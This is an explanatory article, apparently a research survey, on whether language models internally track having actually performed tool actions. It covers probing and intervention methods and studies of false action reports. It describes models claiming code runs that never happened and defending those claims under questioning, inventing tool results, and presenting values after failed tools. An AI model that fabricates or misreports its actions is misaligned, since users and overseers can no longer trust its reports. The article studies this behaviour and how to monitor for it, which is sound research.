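# Whether language models represent internally that they actually performed an action

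## What counts as an action for a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. On its own it can only add text. Developers now connect these models to command lines, search engines, calendars and databases, so that text in the right format triggers a real operation. At the end, the model writes an account of what it did for the user. This account can be false. For example, a model can write "I ran the tests" when no test ran, and researchers have documented many such claims. It is much less clear what happens inside the model when it writes such a sentence. Something in its computation might mark the action as done, separately from the words about it, and the sentence might depend on that mark. Or there might be no such mark, and the model might write the sentence only because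 it is a likely continuation of the text so far.

### How text becomes an action

Language models use tools in a loop. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the call and runs the operation. It adds the output to the model's context (the text from which the model continues) as a tool result. The model then writes another call or an answer. *ReAct* (2022), an early version of this pattern, prompted models with human-written examples that mixed thoughts, actions and observations from the environment.

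A language model can request an action, but other software has to carry it out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, a model asked to send an email or write a file "can describe these actions, but only a tool can perform them". OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes a five-step loop in which the application runs the code at the third step. The application also decides what the model gets back, typically a string in a format the developer chooses. For some tools, such as web search, the AI company's own servers run the code, which saves the developer some work, but the model still only makes the request.

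The model processes the whole exchange as a single sequence of tokens. In the raw format that OpenAI publishes for its open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, the call, result and answer follow one another in that sequence. A special token ends each call and also serves as a stop signal. At that point the harness should stop the model, run the function and append the output under the tool's name. If the harness doesn't stop the model there, the model can keep generating text past the point where the result belonged.

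So an action requires the model to make a call and the harness to execute it. The harness lists what it ran in an execution log, which settles whether it executed the call. The model doesn't write that log and normally never sees it.

### Four facts behind one sentence

Suppose a user asks a coding agent (a model with access to files and a command line) to fix a bug in how a program handles dates. The agent edits a file and finishes with the report "I ran the tests and they passed." This report implies four things: the model wrote a call to run the tests, the harness executed it, the run succeeded, and the user's task is complete. Each can be true while the next is false. The table gives an invented transcript for each kind of failure, with `pytest` as the command that runs the tests.

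| What goes wrong | What the model writes after the edit | What the execution log holds | Tool result in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | The report, straight away | The edit | Nothing about tests |
| A call, but no execution | A call for `pytest` and, in the same breath, the report | The edit | Nothing about tests |
| An execution, but no success | A call for `pytest`; after the result, the report | The edit; `pytest`, which crashed | "ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'dateutil'" |
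| Success, but the task is unfinished | A call for `pytest`; after the result, the report | The edit; `pytest`, which finished | "42 passed", though no test covers the date bug |

If the agent made no call, or its call never ran, the action it reports is fabricated, meaning that it has no entry in the execution log. In the crash case, the action happened, but the agent's claim about its outcome is false. In the last row, the report is entirely true and misleads only a user who takes it as proof that the bug is gone.

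"Succeeded" can mean that a tool ran properly or that it returned the hoped-for result. If `pytest` runs to the end and finds three failing tests, the tool has worked, but the claim "the tests passed" is still false. The result format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has an error flag for a tool that breaks while running, and whoever builds the harness decides whether a failing test suite should also set it.

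Programmers already know this problem from daily work. In *Tool call*, a short glossary entry, Pocock describes an agent that claims to have run tests although the file timestamps have not changed. He advises checking the transcript for an actual call and remembering that nothing happens if the harness fails to execute it.

Measurements also show that one of these facts can hold without another. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) scored agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools with a rule-based checker. The checker tests separately whether the harness executed the required calls, whether the executed arguments were right, whether any change to the stored data was the right one, and whether the values in the answer came from the correct tool results. Three human annotators judged some of the same runs, and their majority disagreed with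 the checker on 18 of 85. In eight of those 18, the agent had executed no tool and described a plausible result. This doesn't show that the annotators were careless, because they had only a description of each task to compare the answers with, and an invented result can look exactly like a real one to someone who sees the answer but not the log.

### What the context contains, and what the model does with it

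In the first three rows of the table, anyone who read the transcript closely could correct the model's report, because the transcript contains either no call, a call with no result after it, or an error message in plain English. The model has the same text in its context, so the information is available to it, but that may not settle whether the model internally represents having performed the action.

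Having a tool call and its result in the context doesn't guarantee that a model's report is based on them. The model also has to compute something like "this was done" from the call and its result, and the report has to depend on that computation. A model could do neither. In training text, an edit to a program is often followed by a statement that the tests pass, so a model could produce that statement from habit, unaffected by an error message a few lines earlier. A difference in internal activations between a transcript with a tool result and one without is, on its own, weak evidence that the model represents having acted, since activations will nearly always differ when the texts differ. An internal signal would be stronger evidence if it were present when the model's own call has run, but absent when the user pastes in someone else's test output or the model only plans to run the tests.

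"Action grounding" is a useful name for this link between a report and a performed action, though *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the ability to infer from the environment whether an action is feasible. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses it for linking an agent's intervention to its consequences.

### Where the transcript cannot settle the matter

The harness can make the context a poor guide to what happened. Gurram examined 469 runs of commercial models in which no tool ran. In 462, the model wrote an action and a final answer in a single output. The harness set no stop signal and gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the episode before the action could run, and many of the answers stated the result the model expected. Gurram attributes this to the model and harness together, and a comparison supports that view. One model, Qwen2.5-14B,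 issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% under a native tool-calling interface. A developer reports a similar fault in a forum post, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. After several successful calls, the agent would output a call in raw form, and the surrounding software would treat it as the final answer and stop. This is only one user's account, but it is plausible.

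In these cases the missing result is still a clue, so a result that carries no information is worse. Anthropic's format makes the content of a tool result optional, which means a bare acknowledgement is valid. A delete command that worked and one that the harness silently dropped could then leave identical text in the context. Everything the model computes is a function of that text, so if two sessions match token for token, the computation inside the model also matches (aside from rounding), and no internal signal could distinguish the deletion from the non-deletion. A model's knowledge that it acted can therefore be at most a correct inference from its context.

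The harness can also run something other than what the model wrote. Gurram deliberately replaced one argument of the first call after the model had written it, for example substituting Manchester for London or shifting a date by 180 days. The agent could detect the swap only from the returned observation. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong under this treatment, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

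Long sessions create a second problem because developers trim them to fit the model's limits. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a method that removes the oldest tool results once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens, and leaves placeholder text in their place. It keeps the three most recent tool uses intact and, by default, keeps the older calls without their results. A model that ran the tests early in a session may later see its `pytest` call followed only by a note that the result was removed. It can then tell that it requested the tests but not whether they passed, unless it recorded the result elsewhere.

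Compaction goes further by replacing the older turns of the conversation with a summary that the model writes itself, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. In an example from the context-editing guide, a session of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand, and the summary includes the lines "Analyzed 52 files across 3 subdirectories" and "Test coverage at 67%". The calls and results behind those lines are gone. From then on, the model's evidence that it did these things is its own summary, which would read the same if it were false. OpenAI has a compaction method that instead produces an encrypted item not meant for people to read, so an outside reader of the transcript cannot check even the summary.

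A model may also report work that another agent did. Claude can start subagents, separate instances that take on part of a job. Anthropic explains that a subagent's calls and results stay in its own conversation and only its final message goes back to the parent. By default the subagent works in the background, so the parent's call immediately returns a status that means "launched", and the findings arrive in a later turn. If the job is to run tests, the parent's context may therefore contain a real call and a real result before any test has run. When the subagent later reports that 42 tests passed, the parent has only that report, not the test output. If the parent then tells the user "I ran the tests", the statement is true of the system as a whole but doubtful for the instance that makes it.

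### Reading and changing the model's internal states

Researchers study what a model computes from its context by examining its hidden states. A typical language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for that token, often several thousand numbers long, called the hidden state at that token and layer. The model uses this vector in later layers and when processing later tokens. Outsiders can read hidden states only in models with public weights, which is why much of this research uses those models.

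A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. For the test-running example, a researcher would collect many sessions, use the execution logs to label each as "ran" or "did not run", and take the hidden state **h** at a fixed point, such as the last token before the report. Training finds a vector of weights **w** and a number *b* such that the score **w**·**h** + *b* is high for sessions in which the tests ran and low for the others. If the probe also works on sessions it did not see in training, the hidden states contain the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can detect. However, the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with running the tests, such as the length of the session or the header of a tool result. Researchers can check for this by training the probe on test runs and trying it on other actions, such as sending emails. Even if the probe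 passes this check, the model itself may not use the information that the probe detects.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC does not account for how rare the positives are, which matters a great deal in a deployed system. If ten of 1,000 reports are fabricated, a probe that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises about 50 false alarms along with the nine true ones, and its AUROC could still be excellent.

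Steering checks whether a direction in the hidden states affects the model's behaviour. The researcher picks a vector **v**, often the average hidden state over sessions in which the tests ran minus the average over sessions in which they did not, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model writes, so that **h** becomes **h** + α**v**. If the model then claims that tests ran when they did not, **v** has some influence on the report. But a large α can disturb nearly anything the model does, so the result means little without a comparison to random vectors of the same length.

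Activation patching replaces hidden states instead of adding to them. The researcher starts with two sessions that differ in one detail, such as a result of "42 passed" in one and an error message in the other. The researcher then copies the hidden state at one token and layer from the first session into the second and lets the model continue. If the report changes from "the tests crashed" to "they passed", the copied state carried information that the report depends on. The researcher can trace where that information is by repeating the swap at other tokens and layers. Swaps between sessions with different tools can help show whether a signal for "done" exists and, if so, whether each tool has its own or all of them share one.

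## Three accounts of what the model represents, and what each predicts

Let *A* be 1 if the execution log records the action and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C* be 1 if the model's report claims the action and 0 if it doesn't. Let *k* be the tool and **h** the hidden state at some token and layer near the report, such as the last token before "I ran the tests". The model has fabricated an action when *C* = 1 and *A* = 0. Identical text gives identical hidden states whatever the log records, so we can distinguish the accounts only in sessions whose text gives some clue to *A*.

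### What counts as representing an action

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a definition of representation drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. This is stricter than the usage common in machine learning, where any hidden state can count as a "representation" and the question would be trivial. For a performed action, the definition requires that **h** differs systematically between *A* = 1 and *A* = 0, that the report depends on the difference, and that the state for "done" can sometimes occur when the log is empty.

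*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement that a representation must be able to be wrong, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything, so the requirement has no place in a test for whether a system represents something. The possibility of error still matters here because it separates two kinds of fabrication. In the first, the model's internal signal wrongly indicates "done" and its report matches the signal. In the second, the signal correctly indicates "not done" but the report contradicts it. A monitor that reads the signal would catch only the second kind.

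### The accounts

The no-distinction account holds that, once *C* is fixed, **h** carries no information about *A* that the model uses in its report. *C* has to be fixed because most claims are true, so a probe that only picked up which sentence the model was about to write would still predict *A* quite well. A stricter version, in which **h** contains no information about *A* at all among sessions with the same claim, is almost certainly false because different transcripts leave different hidden states, so the weaker version is the one worth testing.

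On the tool-specific account, each tool *k* has its own direction **w**ₖ. The score **w**ₖ·**h** + *b*ₖ is high when tool *k* ran and low when it didn't, and the model uses this score when it reports on tool *k*. The same direction doesn't show whether other tools ran. A model could develop separate directions if it learned what a finished test run looks like from programming text and what a sent email looks like from another source, and nothing in its training connected the two.

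On the shared account, one direction **w** indicates whether the model performed an action for all tools, including those left out of the probe's training data. The model would then have something like a general mark for "done".

These accounts are a way to sort the evidence, not rival theories with known defenders. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) draws a similar philosophical distinction for belief. It lists four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation is uniform if the same decoding scheme works across subjects. If a model stored truth along one dimension but flipped the sign from one subject to another, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as a different scheme. On the shared account, the representation is uniform across tools and the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein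 treat uniformity as a matter of degree and as partly pragmatic, because a model with a piecemeal scheme would still track the truth in some sense but would be hard for others to read. Likewise, if the tool-specific account is right, the model distinguishes what it did from what it didn't do, but researchers need a new probe for every tool.

### Deriving the predictions

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) lists the algorithms a model could use to track a changing state and predicts what probing and patching should show for each. In the same way, three measurements can distinguish between the accounts of what a model represents about the actions it performed.

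One test uses only sessions in which the model claims to have used a tool, some honestly and some falsely. The researcher trains a probe to decode *A* on part of these sessions and tests it on the rest. Another test is whether a probe trained on one tool also works on a different tool. The last is to change the signal, by steering or patching, and see whether the model's report changes too.

| Account | Decoding *A* with the claim fixed | Transfer to other tools | Effect of changing the signal |
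|---|---|---|---|
| No distinction | AUROC can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0, depending on how the texts differ | Near 0.5, unless the tools share some surface cue | Reports change no more than after an unrelated edit |
| Tool-specific | High for each tool with its own **w**ₖ | Near 0.5 | Changing the `pytest` signal alters claims about tests but not about emails |
| Shared | High for every tool | High, even for tools absent from training | The same change alters claims about every tool |

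No column is enough by itself. Good transfer could come from a surface cue shared by all tools, and poor transfer fits both the no-distinction and the tool-specific account. The last column separates all three accounts, provided the edit changes only the signal for *A*. Copying an entire hidden state from an email session into a test session would not meet this condition, because it also brings over the topic of email. To test the shared account, a researcher would have to change only the component along **w**.

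### Why a high decoding score favours none of them

Evidence supports one account over the others only if it is more likely under that account. A probe's high AUROC doesn't favor any of the three, because the probe can pick up differences between transcripts that the model never uses.

Models do not always act on information that a probe can read. *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that detects whether a question is answerable with 97.4% balanced accuracy. The model declines to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in tool use in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, four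 models made the wrong choice about calling a calculator on 26.5% to 54.0% of questions. In the two models whose errors the researchers traced in detail, the probe usually identified correctly whether the tool was needed, but the model did the opposite.

The probe's score does not show that these models know better than they act, because the probe learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a study of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, notes this difference. The probe may therefore be assembling a distinction that the model never computes as such. Even if the model does compute it, the score is little evidence of what drives the behaviour.

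Interventions test more directly whether a model uses a representation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) follows an agent through a grid world presented as text. Editing the agent's written reasoning strongly changed which actions it preferred, while targeted edits to highly decodable hidden representations had much less effect. The same may be true of a model's reports about its actions. Its claim that the tests passed might depend mainly on its own earlier sentence "Tests are done, moving on", and hardly at all on the state that a probe reads near the tool result. In that case, the no-distinction account would be correct even if the probe were nearly perfect.

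If an intervention leaves the model's report unchanged, however, that doesn't establish the no-distinction account, because removing a single direction may leave a copy of the information at another token or layer. Harding's test of use calls for an edit that removes all the information later layers could decode and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, which real experiments can only approximate. A successful intervention can also mislead. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, steered Gemma-3-27B with emotion vectors in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The effect looked less specific once they compared it with steering along unrelated learned directions, such as cats, weather and sports. A researcher who steers with a "tests ran" vector should therefore compare it with vectors for irrelevant concepts, not only with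 random vectors of the same length.

### What a probe may read instead

In ordinary sessions, *A* goes together with many other things, and a probe trained on *A* can pick up any of them.

| Rival signal | Why it usually goes with *A* | Where the two come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-result text is present | A call that ran normally leaves a result | The user pastes in someone else's test output |
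| Success or failure | The honest sessions may mostly be successful ones | `pytest` ran and crashed |
| The sentence is true | "I ran the tests" is true exactly when the model ran them | The model writes "I did not run the tests" |
| An intention to deceive | The fabricated sessions may come from models told to lie | The model is honestly mistaken |
| The kind of task | Models may fabricate more on some tasks than on others | The same task, with and without a run |
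| The task needs a tool | Models tend to use tools where they need them | The model needed to run the tests and skipped them |
| The name of the tool | Sessions with a run mention the tool more often | The model only plans to use `pytest` |

Truth is the most awkward of these because the decoding test itself makes it coincide with *A*. If the researcher keeps only sessions that claim the action, the claim is true whenever *A* = 1 and false whenever *A* = 0, so more data of this kind can't separate the two. Sessions in which the model writes "I did not run the tests" can separate them, because for the same value of *A*, a probe for *A* should give the same answer as it does when the model claims the action, while a probe for the truth of the sentence should give the opposite answer.

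Truth probes have already had this problem. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier re-examination of probes that had been highly accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, which the original data lacked, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds that the outcome depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on them from layer 4, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. A probe for *A* could likewise change what it measures from one layer to the next while its score on the training tool stays the same.

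A report about an action also differs from a claim like "Paris is in France" in where the model gets the relevant fact. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes facts that a model holds in its parameters from facts that the prompt supplies. Whether the tests ran is always a fact supplied by the prompt. A truth probe trained on geography might therefore miss a fabricated action even if the model has a good signal for it.

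The kind of task is another strong alternative explanation for a probe's success. Fomin and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at the end of unsafe text they had placed in the model's answer. The features identified the domain of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained on one domain and tested on another, five of the six combinations gave no benefit. Similarly, if a coding agent fabricates test runs mainly in large repositories, a probe could score well on "ran or didn't run" by detecting large repositories.

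Two other explanations involve signals that are present before a call. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a probe that predicted, before the model generated any text, whether it would fail a task without tools, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. This signal can't be a record of having acted, but it could still be present at the end of the session and be mistaken for one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* found that the signal that selects a tool has its effect mostly along the direction the model uses to output the first token of that tool's name. Separate directions for `pytest` and `send_email` could therefore seem to support the tool-specific account when the probe is only detecting two different words.

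A mismatch between a probe and a model's report isn't enough to show deception. Liu and colleagues compared probes with the models' own answers on three question sets and sorted the disagreements. They used the label "deception" only when the probe was right with high confidence and the answer was wrong with high confidence, and even then they made no claim about intent. Such cases were common in only one of the three sets. In most disagreements, the probe or the model had low confidence. A model that reports a test run that never happened may also have only a weak internal signal about whether it ran the test, and so write the most likely sentence.

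### A shared part and a part for each tool

The tool-specific and shared accounts could both be partly right. Suppose that running tool *k* shifts the hidden state by **s** + **u**ₖ, where **s** is common to all tools, **u**ₖ is specific to tool *k*, and these vectors are all at right angles to one another. A probe trained on tool *k* will learn the direction **s** + **u**ₖ, but only **s** will help it detect that another tool *j* ran, because (**s** + **u**ₖ)·(**s** + **u**ⱼ) = |**s**|².

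An example with invented numbers shows how misleading a drop in score on a new tool can be. Suppose the shared component has |**s**|² = 1 and each tool-specific component has |**u**ₖ|² = 3, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe trained on one tool then has an AUROC of 0.92 on that tool and 0.64 on another. A researcher might take the drop as support for the tool-specific account, although a quarter of the squared signal is common to all tools. Averaging the directions from twelve tools cancels much of the tool-specific part and raises the AUROC on a new tool to 0.74. The limit is 0.76, which is the AUROC of a probe along **s** alone.

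Work on truth suggests that models mix general and specific signals. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues report that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth, from definitions to ethics. The probes did poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally poorly when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements broke the instruction. A single probe trained on all of these domains together did well on each. After removing the general directions from the hidden states, the researchers could still find directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the rest. An earlier paper, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), reports that a probe trained on one popular dataset did little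 better than chance on some others. Ying and colleagues argue that such failures don't show that a general direction is missing, because the probe may not have found it.

A probe trained jointly on several tools can appear to have found a shared signal when there is none. If four tools share no signal but each has a strong one of its own (|**u**ₖ| = 6 in the units above), a single probe that adds up the four directions reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on each of them and 0.5 on a fifth tool. This is why the shared account is defined in terms of tools absent from training.

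Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that weights directions by how much the data vary along them explained 98%. Two probes can therefore have a low ordinary cosine and still pick up much the same thing.

The general signal may also be less useful to the model than the specific ones. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model on factual questions, most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for the correct answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it, though they note that factual questions resemble the data behind most of the specific directions. They suggest that a general direction could be a blend of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not involved in producing the answer. If the same is true of actions, one probe might catch fabricated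 reports about many tools even though each report depends on a signal specific to its tool.

### Looking the fact up

The model may leave the evidence where it is, at the tool call and its result, and retrieve it only when writing about the tests. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do this because its attention mechanism can fetch information from any earlier token. The model therefore might not store a marker when a tool finishes and carry it along until the report.

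*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can work. The model places two copies of a piece of reference information at different tokens. One copy, the address, sits next to content that may be needed later, and the other, the pointer, sits at the token where that content is needed. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the content to the pointer's token. In a coding session, the content would be something like "finished, 42 passed" at the tool result, and the pointer would form as the model starts a sentence about tests. This arrangement suits a system that reads from left to right, because the model can't predict which of a hundred tool calls the user will care about.

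Looking up is compatible with either a shared or a tool-specific signal, because it concerns when and where the model works out *A*, not how many directions it uses. But it predicts different probing and patching results than a stored marker does. Suppose the agent runs the tests, edits three more files and then writes its report. A probe should be able to read *A* throughout the edits if the model stores a marker, but may succeed only at the report if the model looks *A* up. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the latter pattern for objects that move between boxes. In a patching experiment, look-up predicts that replacing the states at the tool result should change the report, while replacing those during the edits should have little effect. A researcher who probed only the tokens in between could wrongly conclude that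 the model makes no distinction.

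## False claims about actions: invented code runs, skipped calls and failed tools

A statement like "I ran the tests and they passed" can be false in four ways, ranging from a call the model never made to a task it didn't finish. Researchers have recorded false reports of each kind. Their studies compare what models did with what they claimed, without examining hidden states, and so document behaviour that any account of the models' internals has to explain.

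### Code that o3 could not have run

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a study of an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The pre-release model had no tool for running code, but it told users that it had run Python programs and defended the claim when they questioned it.

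In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a long number and claimed to have checked it with a Python program, but the number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, the model still claimed to have run the program and said it had copied the result incorrectly. The user then asked for the prime the program had actually produced, and the model replied that it no longer had the number because it had closed the Python session.

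In 71 transcripts, the model claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. The researchers were looking for such conversations, so we know the claim recurred, but not how often an ordinary user would see it. No tool result in the context could have come from a laptop like that, so the model wasn't misreading an old one. People who answer technical questions online mention running things on their own machines, and the model could have learned to make similar claims from them.

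Transluce suggests one reason why the defences became so elaborate. OpenAI's reasoning models write private reasoning before each answer, and the software drops it from the context in later turns. When a user asked how o3 had found a number, the steps that produced it were no longer in the context, so the model had to reconstruct them. This could explain why the model invented a method. It explains less well why the model claimed to have run code, since the context still contained no code tool, call or result.

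*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders, the systems that score a model's answers during training, because they rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's remedy was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure. If OpenAI is right, the original training encouraged o3 to claim success, but it may not have affected whether the model also keeps an internal record that contradicts the claim.

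### Calls that the harness dropped

When o3 invented its Python runs, there was no tool call to execute, but in the 469 runs without tool execution that Gurram examined, the model being tested had nearly always written a call. Those runs come from a comparison of 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with 50 to 200 runs per model. A rule-based classifier counted a run as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the answer still claimed a tool result. The fabrication rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower bounds, because the classifier misses about a third of the cases that a language model judge flags in the same runs. The judge flagged 65.5% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs as fabricated.

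GPT-4o executed a tool in every run and Qwen2.5-7B in all but one, so they hardly ever faced the situation in which the other models fabricated. Their fabrication rates of zero therefore don't show that they were more honest. Across all 13 models, the fabrication rate closely follows the share of runs in which no tool ran (rank correlation 0.88).

The 469 runs contain no tool result because the harness ended nearly all of them before the call could execute. But the models differed widely in what they wrote without a result, even under the same harness. According to the judge's labels, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated in 28 of its 30 runs without a tool, DeepSeek-V3 in 24 of 28, and GPT-4o-mini in only 29 of 120. The runs aren't matched, since each model skipped its tools on different tasks, and no human has checked the judge's labels. Even so, the shared harness probably doesn't explain gaps this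 large.

Gurram proposes three repairs: a native tool-calling interface, a stop signal after each action, and a rule that rejects any final answer following an unexecuted action. All three change the harness, not the model, so they could lower the fabrication rate without changing what the model represents about its actions. A low rate in a well-built harness, or a high rate in a careless one, is therefore poor evidence about whether the model represents internally that it performed an action.

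Simulated tools probably did not cause the fabrications either. In a small pilot, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Fabrications of this kind are easy to miss because the invented answer usually includes the right city or meeting. On 306 tasks, a simple text-matching score rated 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers correct, while Gurram's rule-based checker accepted 5.6%. The model also seemed robust in an earlier analysis, apparently rejecting 95% of deliberately corrupted calls, because it had executed almost no calls that could be corrupted.

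### Tools that ran and returned nothing usable

In other studies, the tool ran but returned nothing that answered the question. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items to study this situation. Each is a request for an exact value that exists only in a fictional internal system, such as a bank account balance. The harness forces the model to call the right tool, and every call, including retries, returns the same useless result. Two of the eight failure types return an error status. In the other six, the status is "ok" but the value is missing, unreadable, outdated or blacked out.

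The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without warning or withheld the value for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.10% of responses under a typical operator's prompt, which included an instruction to base its answer on what the tool returned. This figure covers the 688 items in which the tool should have returned the requested value, according to its description. Nearly all the dishonest responses presented a value.

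The fabrication rate depended heavily on whether the tool reported its failure. It was 0.0% when the tool returned a server error or a timeout. When the tool returned "ok", the rate was 45.3% if the value was blacked out and 23.3% if it was unreadable. It was only 3.5% when the result broke off before the value. The model seems to have had the most trouble when something filled the place where the answer belonged. However, the researchers count "The current balance is #Zx!!" as a fabrication, just like an invented amount. A model that repeats an unreadable value has missed a problem but hasn't made anything up, and the headline rate doesn't separate the two errors.

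Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on longer tasks with real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. They introduced nine kinds of fault into 30 tasks and graded the final answers from 2,100 runs against known solutions. Of these runs, 17.3% ended in a confident wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate at 5.5% and Llama-3.1-8B the highest at 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave confident wrong answers more than three times as often.

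The most dangerous fault returned only part of the data, with no sign that any was missing, and led to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750. To check that the content of the result was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure fixed and varied only the result. Partial data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 19.8% for a valid but empty result and 16.0% for an explicit denial.

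In the mechanism called "silent ingestion", the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. Agents repeated the faulty call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, which counts against the idea that they invent answers out of desperation after many failed attempts. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in only 7.0% of runs.

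The revenue case also shows how broadly the study uses "fabricated". The agent did query the data and add up the rows it was given, so an internal signal for "I ran the query" would have been correct, and a monitor reading that signal should not have raised an alert. Half a table can look exactly like a complete, smaller table, so the model may have had no way to infer the fault from its context.

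The two studies disagree on announced errors. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonesty after timeouts, while Kaynar and colleagues found false answers in 14.7% of runs with timeouts. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. If the tool fails during a single lookup, the model has little left to build an answer from, but a long task offers other files and half-finished results. The results also depend on the model. When Kaynar and colleagues sent an explicit denial, DeepSeek-V4 never gave a false answer, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs.

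Both studies tried to bring the rates down. Their measures differ, so the rows below are comparable only within a study.

| Change | Study | False reports before | False reports after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must first state whether it got a usable value | Sethi and colleagues | 14.10% | 0.87% |
| "Check the result" replaces "rely on the result" | Sethi and colleagues | 14.10% | 4.51% |
| "Check the result" added to the existing prompt | Sethi and colleagues | 14.10% | 6.54% |
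| "Report missing data and never invent values" | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| A stronger model and some code check the agent's work | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| The agent acts without writing out its reasoning | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% | 25.6% |

The most effective prompt tells the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a separate line before the answer. Sethi and colleagues think it works because it gives the model something to write other than an answer. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined tells the model what to do when a tool fails. Adding the instruction to three of those frameworks' prompts also helped, though less. Under CrewAI's prompt, the rate on new domains fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Every item in the benchmark is a failure, so the results don't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject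 a good result.

The general instruction to be honest helped much less. It reduced false answers after a denied permission from 15% to 6%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Kaynar and colleagues point out that such an instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed its data is incomplete. Their monitoring system also worked poorly with partial data, because it only intervened after a visible error.

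### Unfinished work that agents report as complete

In these experiments, researchers had placed obstacles in the agents' way. Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents also misreport work they could have done. They gave coding agents five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or checking 240 mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files together fit into each proprietary model's context. The researchers used the transcripts to identify which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool result.

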